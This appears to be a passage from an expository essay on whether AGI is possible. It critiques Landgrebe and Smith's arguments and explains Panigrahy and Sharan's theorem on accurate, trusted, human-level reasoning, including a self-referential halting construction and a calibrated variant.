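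The step from "no perfect model of the brain" to "no AGI" also needs the premise that an AGI must be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and they expect machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. But human drivers crash, and people miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. By this standard, people would not be generally intelligent either. Rapaport thinks that an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability. He adds that people manage with partial models of the world, and that a complete model would be too much for anyone to use.

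Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. But an agent can correct its errors by looking again. Suppose that a driver's estimate of another car's position is off by 1 centimetre, and that the error doubles every second. After ten seconds with closed eyes, the driver is wrong by about 10 metres. If the driver looks every second and gets back to an error of 1 centimetre each time, the error never exceeds 2 centimetres. Exponential error is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict what a particular brain will do next month, but an emulation of that brain that drifted from the original person's behaviour would not necessarily be less intelligent.

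They also argue that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT could arguably already respond that way, though he did not think it understood what it was saying.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, Panigrahy and Sharan define their terms exactly and prove a more limited result. They consider systems that can either answer a question or say "don't know".

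- A system is **accurate** if every answer it gives is correct. It can say "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people **trusts** a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

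Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not claim that people can outdo every AI. The theorem allows for a human-level system that makes mistakes, or an accurate one that nobody trusts.

An earlier preprint, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), gave nearly the same definitions but used "safe" where the 2026 version uses "accurate", and "AGI" where it uses "human-level reasoning". It defined trust as general scientific acceptance that the system was safe, without mentioning a particular group. The new terms fit the theorem better, because under the old ones a system that gave correct instructions for making a poison would count as safe, and one that made a single arithmetic error would not. The 2026 version also extends the theorem to other properties of programs, such as whether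 they ever enter a harmful state. The preprint only suggested that such an extension was possible.

Their main example is program verification. A program is "well-behaved" if it stops on every input, and a system *A* has to say whether a given program is well-behaved. If *A* involves no chance and always finishes, a short program is enough to defeat it:

```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) == "well-behaved":
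        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

This construction uses the same method as `contrary`. An accurate *A* can never output "well-behaved", so the program stops. A person who assumes that *A* is accurate can work this out, but *A* can only output "don't know".

In this simple version, the person does not really need to trust *A*. The program takes no input, so anyone can run it and see that it stops. Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that use chance or sometimes never finish. There the program takes two inputs, a program *P* and a text *T* that may be a step-by-step record of *A* at work:

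```
godel_program(P, T):
    if T is a valid record of A declaring P well-behaved:
        return "Not " followed by P(P, T)
    else:
        return 0
```

The proof has four steps:

1. Checking the record takes a finite time. If *T* is not a valid record of that kind, the program returns 0 and stops.
2. If *T* is valid, *A* has declared *P* well-behaved. If *A* is accurate, *P* stops on every input, including the pair (*P*, *T*), so `godel_program` stops as well. Therefore, if *A* is accurate, `godel_program` is well-behaved.
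3. Suppose *A* declared `godel_program` itself well-behaved, and give the program its own text and the record of that declaration. It would have to return "Not " followed by whatever it returns on this same input. No finite text is the same as itself with "Not " in front, so the program never returns, and *A*'s declaration is false. An accurate *A* therefore never makes it.
4. People who trust *A* assume that it is accurate. From step 2 they conclude that `godel_program` is well-behaved, which *A* can never say.

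Panigrahy and Sharan state the third step without the condition that *A* is accurate, but the step requires it. A system that classified every program as well-behaved would wrongly classify this one as well-behaved too. The omission doesn't affect the theorem, which applies only to accurate systems.

The human solution depends on trust in step 2. There are infinitely many pairs (*P*, *T*), so nobody can test them all. If *A* has ever approved a program that loops on the pair in question, `godel_program` loops too. Without trust, people can prove only that `godel_program` is well-behaved if *A* is accurate.

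### Whether the system can make the same assumption

*A* might be able to check the whole proof and even print "if *A* is accurate, then `godel_program` is well-behaved". But it cannot assume that it is accurate and print the conclusion without the condition. If it did, `godel_program` would loop on reading the record of that output, and *A* would be inaccurate.

The makers of *A* could build a new system that takes *A*'s accuracy as a premise and approves `godel_program`. Panigrahy and Sharan reply, much as Lucas did, that the new system has a `godel_program` of its own.

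This reply is correct, but it also shows that the solver need not be human. Consider a system *B* that answers "well-behaved" for *A*'s `godel_program` and "don't know" for everything else. If *A* is accurate, so is *B*, and *B* solves the problem that *A* cannot. *B* is hardly intelligent, but it succeeds because its answer, unlike *A*'s, has no effect on what the program does. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and any other person or machine that trusts it.

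We can set a person a problem that works like the environment built to defeat a given agent. Suppose Ana never says anything false, and her colleagues know this. A clerk asks her whether a lamp will be on at noon. The clerk will switch it on at noon unless she has answered "yes". If Ana says "yes", the lamp stays off and she is wrong, so she doesn't say it, and the lamp comes on. Her colleagues can predict this with certainty, and Ana can follow their reasoning, but she can't give the correct answer.

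Ana would not meet the definition of human-level reasoning on this task, because other people have a provably correct solution that she can never give. This argument does not require the lamp to be a program or Ana to be an algorithm, since the clerk only has to listen to her, not simulate her. The definition is too strong to describe what one person can do, because it compares each system with whichever human happens to have a solution.

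Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall. They think the worst cases are worth knowing about, as Gödel's and Turing's were. They also suggest, more tentatively, that general-purpose systems may in practice meet problems that refer to the system itself.

They extend the theorem to planning by encoding a program's run as a planning problem, much as Chapman did. If *A* always finishes, some problem of this kind has a solution that *A* cannot find but people who trust *A* can. But each situation in these problems allows only one move, so an agent that kept making the available move would reach the goal without having predicted that it would.

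### Allowing rare errors

The definition of accuracy rules out even a small chance of a wrong answer. Suppose we relax it, so that *A* may be wrong about one program in a million, and people trust it only to that extent. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because *P* may be one of the programs *A* is wrong about. People who trust *A* can no longer prove that `godel_program` is well-behaved. *A* could also wrongly declare `godel_program` well-behaved and still meet the relaxed standard.

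Panigrahy and Sharan relax the accuracy requirement in a different way. They call *A* calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability *p* above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of *p*. The same must hold for the answer "does not halt". They describe a program that estimates *p* by running *A* many times on the program's own text. It loops forever if the estimate is above 1/2 and halts if it is below.

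| How often *A* answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is *A* calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | No |
| Sometimes, but less than half the time | At least 99% | No |
| Never | At least 99% | It can be |

A calibrated system that always finishes can therefore never answer "halts" about this program, although the program almost certainly halts. According to the theorem, *A* must always answer "don't know", but the definition also allows "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

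This definition allows some wrong answers, but *A* must still come close to the truth about every program. We usually judge calibration over many cases. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A system that met this kind of standard for halting could still be badly wrong about one specially built program, just as a good forecaster can be badly wrong about one day.
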